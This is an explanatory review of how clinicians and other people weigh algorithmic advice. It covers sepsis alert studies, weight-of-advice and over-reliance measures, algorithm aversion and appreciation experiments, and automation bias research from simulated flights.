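# How people and clinical teams use algorithmic advice: reasoning, deference and moral responsibility

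## What algorithmic decision tools are and how deference to them is measured

An algorithmic decision tool is software that gives a prediction, an alert or a recommendation to a person who then makes the final decision. Hospitals use these tools to identify patients who may be getting worse and to mark suspicious spots on scans. Some judges see a tool's output when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The software makes mistakes, so the person needs to be able to tell good advice from bad. People can err by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice, and researchers in psychology, aviation and medicine have developed ways to count both errors.

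### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is an uncontrolled reaction to infection that damages the organs, and treatment is more effective the earlier it starts. In December 2022, two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER, a neural network that computes a patient's risk of sepsis within the next four hours. It updates the risk every hour using laboratory results, vital signs and other data from the record. When the risk passes a set threshold, a notice appears the next time a nurse opens the chart, with a warning and the main factors behind the risk score (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that she will notify the physician immediately. She can also close the chart without answering.

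Nurses chose to notify the physician in about 55% of alerts and left only 5.9% unanswered. The physician then made a separate decision about antibiotics and fluids, so the model's output affected treatment only after two human judgements.

Neither of them was a formality. The hospitals had set the threshold so that the model would catch about 80% of sepsis cases, and in earlier work only 20.1% of its alerts at that setting had been correct. A nurse who passed on every alert would mostly be calling about patients without sepsis, while a nurse who dismissed them all would throw away the warnings that mattered. (A call to a physician is cheap, of course, and passing on an alert that turns out to be false need not be a mistake.)

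After the launch, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% projected from the earlier period. The study was not randomized, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. It also can't show whether nurses deferred to the alert, because nobody recorded what they thought before it appeared. A nurse who clicked "will notify" may have changed her mind because of the alert, or she may have already been planning to call.

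### Scores, alerts, marked images and written advice

COMPOSER's basic output is a risk score, a number that a clinician could consult or ignore. A hospital turns a score into an alert by choosing a threshold and interrupting someone's work when a patient crosses it. *Alert to Action* describes a single sepsis model at Ochsner, another American health system, that sorts patients into four risk categories. The hospital shows staff interruptive alerts only for the top two, to limit interruptions.

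These systems produce many false alarms. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined a widely sold model, the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, over 31,951 hospital stays. They found that 14.5% of positive predictions were correct when they counted only the highest score from each stay, and 4% when they counted every prediction. Staff responses to such systems vary widely from place to place. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as well as the model. TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University, asks the clinician to confirm the diagnosis, dismiss the alert or pause it. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022)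 report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that clinicians at five hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

Image-reading aids analyze images that the clinician is already looking at, so the clinician can check the software's suggestions against the picture. The software may outline a region of a scan or propose a category for how suspicious a mammogram is. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths on the live colonoscopy video, compared with 40.4% without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, counts this result among the strongest evidence of benefit.

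A large language model gives advice in prose, such as a list of possible diagnoses with reasons for each, and the user can ask follow-up questions. This makes deference harder to score, because a reply may contain one good suggestion and two poor ones, and a user may accept only part of it. Most existing measures assume that a person either accepts or rejects the advice and that the right answer is known. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that generated text often has no fixed right answer.

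### Three lines of research

The oldest work in this area compared people's predictions with those of formulas. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies in which trained professionals and a simple statistical rule predicted outcomes such as success in training, return to crime and recovery from psychosis. In nearly all of them, the rule did as well as the professionals or better. This result gave people a reason to consult formulas, but it left open how professionals would use a formula's answer once they had it.

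As computers took over more of the flying and engine monitoring, pilots spent more time supervising. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" for the habit of using an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. Researchers in this tradition distinguish two kinds of error, both of which they looked for in simulated cockpits. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error is following the aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it.

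Both kinds of error can occur in the emergency department. A nurse who would normally have noticed a patient's confusion and fast breathing, but relaxes because no alert has appeared, makes an omission error. If the alert threshold misses about one sepsis case in five, she will have opportunities to make this error. A physician who starts treatment because of an alert, despite a good alternative explanation in the chart, makes a commission error. A computer program at Leeds was already suggesting diagnoses for acute abdominal pain in the early 1970s. Software that prints an interpretation on a heart tracing, prompts the reader of a mammogram or warns about a prescription later spread and put ordinary clinicians in a position similar to a pilot's. Researchers then applied the terms from cockpit research to medicine. Most of the experimental work is now medical. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted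 Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, of which 149 were medical.

The third line comes from the psychology of advice between people, and it contributed the standard experiment.

### Measuring how far a person moves

Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced the judge-advisor design in 1995. A participant, the "judge", gives a first estimate, receives an estimate from an advisor, and then gives a final one. The advisor can be a person or an algorithm. Because the experimenter has both of the judge's answers, she can compute the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the judge travelled:

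weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a clinician estimates a patient's risk of a complication at 20%, sees that the tool's estimate is 40%, and revises hers to 26%. She has moved 6 of the 20 percentage points between the two estimates, so the weight she gave the advice is 6/20 = 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. A weight of 0.5 means she averaged the two estimates, which is sensible when both sources are about equally accurate and err independently.

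The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, gives a negative weight when the person moves away from the advice, and gives a weight above 1 when the person moves past it. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.3 could come from a group in which everyone moved three tenths of the way or from one in which three people in ten adopted the advice and the rest ignored it. The main limitation is that the weight measures how much the advice influenced the estimate, not whether it improved it. If the patient's true risk was 15%, our clinician's small move towards 40% made her estimate less accurate.

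Still, the measure is useful for comparisons. An experimenter can show two groups the same number, attribute it to an algorithm for one group and to a human expert for the other, and see which group shifts its estimates further toward it. Research on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation (discounting or favouring advice because it comes from an algorithm) relies heavily on this design.

### Counting right and wrong advice

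Many decisions are a choice between distinct answers, such as whether or not a scan shows pneumonia. For these, the simplest measure of deference is the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their initial answer to adopt the advice. To tell whether switching helped, researchers also need to know the correct answer.

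Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. The desirable ones are following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice when the person would have been right alone, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice when the person's own answer is wrong.

Suppose a study measures deference by having a doctor judge whether each of 100 chest X-rays shows pneumonia, see a tool's answer for each, and judge again.

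| Doctor's first answer | Tool's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The advice was wrong in 15 cases that the doctor had right, and she switched to it in 6 of them, so her over-reliance is 6/15, or 40%. The advice was right in 30 cases that she had wrong, and she kept her own answer in 12, so her under-reliance is 12/30, also 40%. Small denominators are common in this kind of work and make the estimates imprecise. With 6 switches in 15 cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 68%.

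The calculation excludes the other 55 cases, in which the person's first answer already matched the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same scheme, explains that in such cases it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the tool or on her own judgement.

Some studies count differently. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 experiments used an older convention, under which any wrong final answer counts as over-reliance if the advice was also wrong and as under-reliance if the advice was right. By that convention, the doctor's over-reliance is 16 out of 25, or 64%, and her under-reliance is 12 out of 75, or 16%. Her behaviour is the same, but a reader who saw only these percentages would think she deferred far too often and was rarely too stubborn. Percentages from different papers therefore often can't be compared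 without checking the denominators.

### Why agreement proves little

Two competent judges of the same scans would be expected to agree often, so a doctor can agree with a tool in most cases without deferring to it much. After seeing the advice, the doctor in the example agrees with the tool in 79 cases out of 100, but she had already agreed with it in 55 before seeing it. She switched to the tool's answer in the other 24, and 18 of those switches corrected her own mistakes.

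A study therefore needs some record of what people would have decided without the tool. One way to get it is to ask for a first judgement before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. But someone who has to commit to an answer first has thought about the case, which a busy clinician with the advice already on her screen may not have done, so these experiments could understate over-reliance in practice. Von Felten and colleagues saw that repeated advice could also shift people's first judgements on later cases, so they included case order in their analysis of an experiment in which 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a tool's help.

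The alternative is a comparison group that works without the tool. If 50 out of 100 clinicians get a case wrong after seeing wrong advice, and 20 out of 100 comparable clinicians get it wrong with no advice, the advice accounts for about 30 of the 50 errors, although the comparison can't show which clinicians it misled. This is also the natural way to detect omission errors, because a missed finding counts as one only if people without the aid would have caught it more often. The tool must not influence the comparison group, but a clinician who alternates between cases with and without it may carry habits from the aided cases into the unaided ones. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with this kind of behaviour change.

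Asking people how advice affects them does not replace either method. The physicians Henry and colleagues interviewed about TREWS said an alert might make them think of another diagnosis, but they distinguished this from being swayed. They may well be right, but an interview cannot establish that.

In hospital data, the standard of correctness may also depend on the clinicians. The COMPOSER study counted patients as septic only if they had signs of organ dysfunction, a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. Clinicians order the cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders affects the record researchers later use to judge it. The 38% of TREWS alerts that clinicians confirmed is a measure with the same weakness if the alert itself led some clinicians to confirm. Experiments avoid this problem by using cases where the correct answer is already known, for instance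 from a biopsy.

### Whether the pair beats its members

Complementarity means that a person and a tool together do better than either does alone. The doctor in the invented study was right in 60 cases on her own and in 72 with advice, but the tool alone was right in 75, so there was no complementarity. It was possible, though, because she would have been right in 90 cases if she had followed the advice whenever it was right and kept her own answer whenever that was right.

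The same numbers show why eliminating over-reliance regardless of the effect on accuracy is a poor goal. If she had adopted every recommendation without looking, her over-reliance would have been 100% and her score 75, three higher than when she used her own judgment. Always deferring to a more accurate tool can be reasonable for someone who cannot tell its good advice from its bad. But her involvement then adds nothing, and the patient is at risk whenever the tool is less accurate than its reputation suggests.

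Real trials produce this pattern too. In one that Sánchez reviews, physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Group averages like these cannot show whether the physicians rejected good advice or never asked the questions that would have produced it.

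## How people weigh an algorithm's advice against their own judgement

A person who has her own estimate and a tool's estimate must decide how far to move towards the tool's. If researchers know how large the errors in each usually are, they can calculate the best combination of the two estimates and compare it with what people do. In most experiments people move too little. Their decisions also depend on factors other than accuracy, including whether they have seen the algorithm fail and whether the alternative is their own opinion or somebody else's.

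### The best possible weight

Emergency doctors sometimes have to guess an unconscious patient's weight to choose a drug dose. Suppose a doctor's guesses have a standard deviation of error of 10 kg, and a tool that works from body measurements has one of 5 kg. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The doctor can combine the two estimates by giving the tool a weight *w* and herself the rest:

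combined estimate = (1 − w) × doctor's estimate + w × tool's estimate

The variance of an estimate's error is the square of its standard deviation, so here it is 100 for the doctor and 25 for the tool. The variance of the combined error is (1 − w)² × 100 + w² × 25, which is smallest when

w = human variance / (human variance + tool variance) = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

If the doctor guesses 90 kg and the tool estimates 80 kg, she should settle on 82 kg. Over many patients, the errors in estimates combined this way would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 kg, slightly less than the tool's 5 kg. Her guess helps even though it is less accurate than the tool's estimate, because her errors sometimes cancel the tool's.

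However, the gain is easy to lose. In this example, combining the two estimates beats using the tool alone only if the doctor gives the tool a weight between 0.6 and 1. If she weights them equally, the standard deviation is 5.6 kg, which is worse than the tool's own.

Errors are often not independent. Swelling from retained fluid might mislead both the doctor and the tool, for instance. If the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 when they are unrelated, 1 when they rise and fall together), the best weight becomes

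w = (σ_H² − ρσ_Hσ_T) / (σ_H² + σ_T² − 2ρσ_Hσ_T)

where σ_H and σ_T are the standard deviations for the human and the tool. With a correlation of 0.5 this gives (100 − 25) / (125 − 50) = 1, and the doctor should simply adopt the tool's estimate. Her guess no longer cancels enough of the tool's error to make up for the error it adds. With an even higher correlation the best weight would exceed 1, which means moving past the tool's estimate and further away from her own. (This happens because the tool is the more accurate of the two. If it were less accurate, correlation would lower its weight.) Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, make the same point in a more general model, in which the value of a recommendation depends on what it adds to the information the person already has.

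Clinicians rarely know any of these quantities. A hospital may have an error rate for the tool, measured on another hospital's patients, but it almost never has one for the individual doctor. The formula also assumes a single error rate for all cases, while a real tool may be accurate for common kinds of patient and poor for unusual ones. The formula is more useful as a standard in experiments than as a guide to clinical decisions.

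### How far people move

When a person's own estimate and the advice are equally accurate and independent, moving halfway to the advice is best. Across 129 datasets from judge-advisor experiments, with 17,296 participants and mostly human advisors, people moved 39% of the way on average. They moved 32% when the experimenter had described the advisor as low in quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it was favourable. The difference between the low and neutral figures could easily be due to chance.

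Some of these shifts are more mistaken than others. A weight of 0.32 is about right for an advisor whose typical error is one and a half times one's own. A weight of 0.37 is too low for an anonymous equal. The 0.48 given to advisors believed to be good is roughly right for an equal, so people seem to treat these advisors as no better than themselves. The true averages may be a little lower, because researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero, and there were signs that studies with small shifts were missing from the published record.

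A doctor may give the tool too little weight because she overrates her own accuracy or because she underrates the tool's. Suppose our doctor believes that her own standard deviation is 4 kg when it is really 10. Her best weight would then seem to be 16 / (16 + 25), or 0.39. She would reach the same figure if she judged her own accuracy correctly but thought the tool's standard deviation was 12.5 kg instead of 5. Her behaviour would be the same in both cases, but evidence that the tool is good would help only with the second mistake. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied people checking facts with AI predictions. They attribute the weak response to those predictions more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to a low opinion of the AI.

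In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies to see which individual responses produce such averages. They sorted the judgements by whether people kept their first answer, adopted the advice completely or settled somewhere in between. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people kept their first answer more often than they compromised.

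Accuracy depends on whether people combine the tool's estimate with their own or choose between the two. If every doctor in the example gave the tool a weight of 0.39, their errors would have a standard deviation of 6.4 kg. If 39% of them adopted its estimate and the rest ignored it, the average weight given to the tool would be the same, but the standard deviation across the group would be 8.4 kg. The second figure assumes that doctors have no sense of which estimate is better. Doctors who adopted the tool's estimate only when they could tell their own was poor would do better.

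### What happens after people see an algorithm err

People might give an algorithm too little weight because they have watched it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people, mostly in their early twenties, played business school admissions officers. They predicted how well real past students had done, as a percentile of the class, from information such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information.

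The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. A second saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results, and a third made their own forecasts and saw the model's as well. The fourth group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten new students. The choice applied to all ten, and participants earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

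In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen a forecasting model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. The model was more accurate than the humans in all five experiments, so people who turned it down could expect to lose money. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

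The most convincing evidence comes from the group that saw both sets of forecasts. Participants who had seen only the model's forecasts might reasonably have expected it to be more accurate, and they couldn't have known that their own forecasts would be worse. Those who saw both could compare them directly, although 15 cases are few and the model would not have been more accurate in every one. Pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation either, because the effect persisted in the fourth experiment, where the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

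The study's all-or-nothing choice is also unlike most clinical work. A doctor can usually accept part of a tool's recommendation, and it is often best to combine the tool's advice with their own judgement. In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

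Many clinicians often see their tools make mistakes. A nurse who gets mostly false sepsis alerts, as the nurses at UC San Diego Health probably did, may conclude that the model is bad. A single laboratory session can't show how such impressions develop over weeks of use.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported an apparently opposite result. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. The true weight was 164 pounds. Half read that the advice was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm simply took the average. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it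 was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people.

The effect also appeared in tasks that seem less mathematical. People forecasting the chart positions of pop songs gave advice a weight of 0.37 when it came from an algorithm and 0.21 when it came from other people. When they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the experiment on attraction. On average, the researchers expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight than advice from other people.

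These comparisons between an algorithm and another advisor do not show whether people gave the algorithm enough weight. A further experiment with 671 people suggests that they gave it too little. Participants read that their advice came either from one person, chosen at random from a pool of 314, or from an algorithm that used all 314 people's estimates. They gave the single person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. The best weight is 0.5 for one person of equal ability. For the average of 314 unbiased and independent guesses, it would be 314/315, or almost 1, because averaging divides the error variance by 314. Real guesses share some errors, so the true figure would be lower. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the single person, but the weight they gave it was further below the best weight.

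### Experts who took little advice

The participants most like clinicians behaved differently. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people who worked in American national security, many of whom made forecasts in their jobs, and compared them with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated the weight in the photograph and the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack, and Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by a certain date. They then saw advice that the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or people, and answered again.

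The public gave more weight to the algorithm than to the human advisors. The professionals gave little weight to either, which made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled as human, but the public did better than the professionals when the same advice was labelled as an algorithm's.

This is only weak evidence about expertise. The accuracy result rests on three events, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12%, and they happened two days before the deadline. The two groups also differed in age, sex and the prize on offer. The professionals discounted human advice too, so their behaviour looks more like confidence in their own judgement than a dislike of algorithms. The same could be true of an experienced doctor who ignores a tool. If so, replacing the tool with a respected colleague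 might not help much.

### Reconciling aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether seeing an algorithm perform makes people less likely to choose it, while Logg and colleagues tested whether people prefer an algorithm to another human advisor before they have seen either perform. One experiment by Logg and colleagues connects the two questions. It reused a task from Dietvorst and colleagues' paper, in which people rank American states by airline passenger numbers, but included only the version without feedback. Of the participants choosing between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's. Of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own, 66% chose the algorithm's.

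| What people compared | Had they seen the algorithm err? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same advice with an algorithm or human label | No | Weight of 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people |
| An algorithm's estimate or another participant's | No | 88% chose the algorithm |
| An algorithm's estimate or their own | No | 66% chose the algorithm |
| An algorithm's forecasts or their own | Yes, over 15 cases | Fewer chose the algorithm than in groups that had not seen it perform |

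Logg and colleagues point out that, without feedback, people in the earlier experiments had also either preferred the algorithm or been indifferent, so the findings are compatible. People often start with a good opinion of algorithms but easily lose it once they see mistakes, and throughout they weigh it against their opinion of themselves. Later writers who cited the 2015 paper as proof that people generally distrust algorithms overstated its findings.

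Clinicians usually compare a tool's advice with their own judgement, have expertise, and have seen the tool make mistakes. These experiments suggest that this combination is the least favourable to relying on the tool, so we would expect clinicians to use it too little. A general preference for algorithms is therefore a less plausible explanation for the opposite problem, in which clinicians accept the tool's errors without checking.

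### What people think algorithms are good for

The task also matters. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed that people prefer an AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and don't think the task requires treating someone as an individual. MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example of a task that meets both conditions. To test the proposal, Qin and colleagues combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, and coders rated each study's setting on the two dimensions.

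Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. Elsewhere they preferred humans by 0.50, a medium one. The paper's supplement divides the settings further, using the median ratings as cut-offs. The preference for humans was strongest, at 0.70, where people saw the AI as less capable and individual treatment as unimportant. It was 0.36 where the AI seemed capable but the task called for individual treatment, so seeming capable was not enough on its own to make people prefer AI.

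The explanation leaves much of the variation between studies unexplained. Even in the favourable settings, the supplement's range for a typical new study's result runs from a preference for humans of 0.26 to a preference for AI of 0.66. The coders rated settings that other researchers had chosen for their own reasons, so other features of those settings may be responsible for the differences. Many of the outcomes were attitudes, which showed stronger appreciation than behaviour did. The studies date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot built on a large language model.

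Two other reviews from 2025 found a mild average reluctance. In *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela put it at about 0.2 standard deviations across 440 results from consumer research. They argue that it depends heavily on context and often results from how researchers study it. In *From Tools to Agents* (2025), Li, Lai and Wang combined 287 results from over 119,000 people. They also found a small reluctance and report that it is shrinking.

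In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that participants were less willing to use medical care from a computer than from a human provider, and were willing to pay less for it. The researchers attribute this to a worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about one's own case. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human provider who made the decision.

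That last condition describes an algorithmic decision tool, so patients may object less to a doctor who consults one than to a machine that replaces her. But the worry itself is sometimes justified. A tool can only use the information it receives, and a particular patient may differ from the others in a way that no field in the record captures. (People's objections to machines making moral decisions are a different matter and do not depend on accuracy in the same way.)

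### Knowing something the tool does not

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book favoured formulas over professional judgement, gave a famous example of when to override a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should override the formula, because the injury is certain, the formula doesn't include it, and its effect on cinema-going is large and obvious.

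Most private information in a hospital is less clear-cut. Suppose a tool predicts that a patient will stay for six days. The doctor knows that the patient has no safe home to return to, which isn't in the tool's data. Among otherwise similar patients, this adds about three days to a stay. Her best estimate is the tool's six days plus these three, or nine. If she instead makes her own estimate of ten days from scratch and averages it with the tool's six, she gets eight and has adjusted too little.

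For another patient, she has no information beyond what the tool already uses. The tool again predicts six days, she estimates eight, and she averages them to get seven. She should have stayed at six. Because she gives her own estimate the same weight in both cases, she moves too far from the tool's prediction for this patient and not far enough for the previous one.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) tested for what they call naïve advice-weighting, the habit of giving an algorithm's advice a constant weight whether or not one has useful information that the algorithm lacks. Participants in their online experiment predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available, and sometimes had such information. They tended to apply the same weight either way, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

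In a second experiment, people made 25% less error when they could see which information the algorithm used, even though its inner workings stayed hidden. That makes sense, because people can't tell whether a fact is missing from a prediction unless they know what went into it. In a third experiment, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced error by 34%. The participants were predicting sales online. A clinician has a harder job, since she may not know how much a given fact should change the prediction.

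A clinician should override an algorithm when she knows something that its inputs neither include nor reflect, and that has a large enough effect to change the decision. For example, a sepsis alert may depend on a high level of lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis. A nurse who knows that the patient had a seizure an hour ago has another explanation for the lactate and good reason to give the alert less weight, though the seizure doesn't rule out infection. A feeling that the patient "looks ill" is harder to use, because it may reflect something missing from the record or may come from the same fast pulse that has already raised the score.

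Counting such a sign twice is correlation neglect, treating two sources as independent when they share information. The doctor could make the same mistake with the patient who has no safe home. If the tool's inputs include earlier admissions that were long for the same reason, its prediction already includes part of the three days, and the doctor should add only the rest.

Researchers can check whether a clinician has useful private information. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose looking at cases that are indistinguishable to the algorithm. If 100 patients have the same recorded data, the algorithm must give them all the same prediction. If the patients a clinician worries about deteriorate more often than the others, she is using information the algorithm lacks. If they don't, her overrides within that group are no better than chance.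 A hospital could run this check only if it recorded her judgements before the outcomes were known.

Radiologists do not seem to combine AI predictions well with their own information. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz compared radiologists' use of AI predictions with the best possible use, in a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information and did not account for the overlap between the two.

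In the body-weight example with a correlation of 0.5, underweighting the tool as much as people typically do in advice experiments adds far more error than wrongly assuming independence. A doctor who assumes independence gives the tool a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, and her standard deviation rises only from 5.0 to 5.3 kg. If she gives it the typical experimental weight of 0.39, her standard deviation rises to 7.3 kg.

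Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. The later fact-checking study by Agarwal and Moehring similarly found that the best arrangement was for the AI to decide the cases it was confident about and for people to decide the rest after seeing its prediction, though showing them the prediction added almost nothing to accuracy.

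## Why people stop checking an automated aid

In most experiments on advice, people give an algorithm too little weight. But researchers who study cockpits and prescribing software often find that people accept an aid's advice too readily, missing mistakes they could catch by checking information that is easy to reach. Part of the reason may be that the experiments usually made participants form their own estimate first, a step that a pilot or doctor with an automated aid can skip.

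### Three routes to the same mistake

Suppose a doctor orders a painkiller that is dangerous for people with failing kidneys. The prescribing software should warn her but doesn't, and she signs the order, although the patient's kidney results are in the chart. She may never have opened the results. She may have looked at them without registering the abnormal value. Or she may have understood the value but assumed the software would have warned her if it mattered.

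She makes the same omission error in each case, so a researcher can't tell which of these happened by counting errors. The researcher can check a computer log to see whether she opened the results. If she did, the researcher still has to find out whether she took in the value, perhaps by asking her what it was. Asking why she signed the order is less reliable. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator in the 1990s, the pilots were prone to "remember" warning signs that had never appeared.

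A remedy for one of these failures can be useless for another. A reminder to open the kidney results might help a doctor who hadn't looked at them, but not one who had read them and trusted the software more.

### An aid that missed six events in a hundred

Some of the clearest evidence that people monitor less when they have an aid comes from a NASA-funded project in the late 1990s, which Skitka describes in *Automation*. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights lasting just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick and had to respond to 100 events over the session. They pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge went into the red, and a reset button when three gauges went into the red at once.

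Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The other half had only the map and gauges. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the aided students that the aid could make both kinds of error, and had told them that the map and gauges were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
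|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Misses among the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved performance overall, but it also led students to miss events that those without it almost always caught. Both groups had the same instruments and the same events, so general inattention can't explain the difference. Commission errors, which meant following the aid's wrong instructions, were even more common. Only one aided student resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

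Skitka's report also gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, which does not match the average of 2.44 misses. Missing 2.44 out of six leaves 3.56, or 59%. The average is probably the correct figure, because it fits the group's total: 83.03 ordinary events, 3.56 unannounced ones and 2.08 resisted instructions add up to exactly 88.67. (The scoring of misses was lenient, too. Any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event, even if it was the wrong button.)

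On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they missed these events. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, according to the report's table of correlations, although its text describes the opposite relationship. This correlation is hard to interpret because a student who follows a wrong instruction without looking at the gauge never learns that it was wrong, so making errors could itself improve her opinion of the aid.

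Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks made more errors of both kinds. They answered after the flights, so they may have been describing behavior they had noticed in themselves. The experiment shows that the aid reduced monitoring, but it didn't record eye movements, so it can't show whether students stopped looking at the gauges or looked at them less carefully.

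### Testing whether people discount what they see

When the aid gave a wrong instruction, a student could also have seen that a gauge was normal and believed the aid anyway. Skitka tested this possibility in three studies that removed the need to check the gauges. Participants read a scenario that described the computer's message and the gauge readings equally plainly, then chose what to do.

In one experiment, 70 students imagined that they were flying an airliner and had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student chose between following the computer and following the gauges 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for each (90%, 80% or 50%) and with an airport either near or far away. Skitka scored each choice +1 for the computer and −1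 for the gauges.

The average score was 0.01, so there was no overall preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, most people followed it. When the two were equally reliable, people showed no significant preference. Individuals differed, however. The most common scores were +0.33 and −0.33, which correspond to following the computer in 12 and 6 of the 18 choices, respectively. Some people may therefore favour a computer's message even when they have read the evidence against it.

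The other two studies involved a car whose engine might be overheating (69 students) and a nuclear reactor with the same problem (61 students). One source indicated that the machine should be stopped, and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. Again, participants showed no overall preference for the computer, with averages of −0.01 and 0.04, but they tended to follow whichever source indicated that the machine should be stopped. In the reactor study, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a need for shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did.

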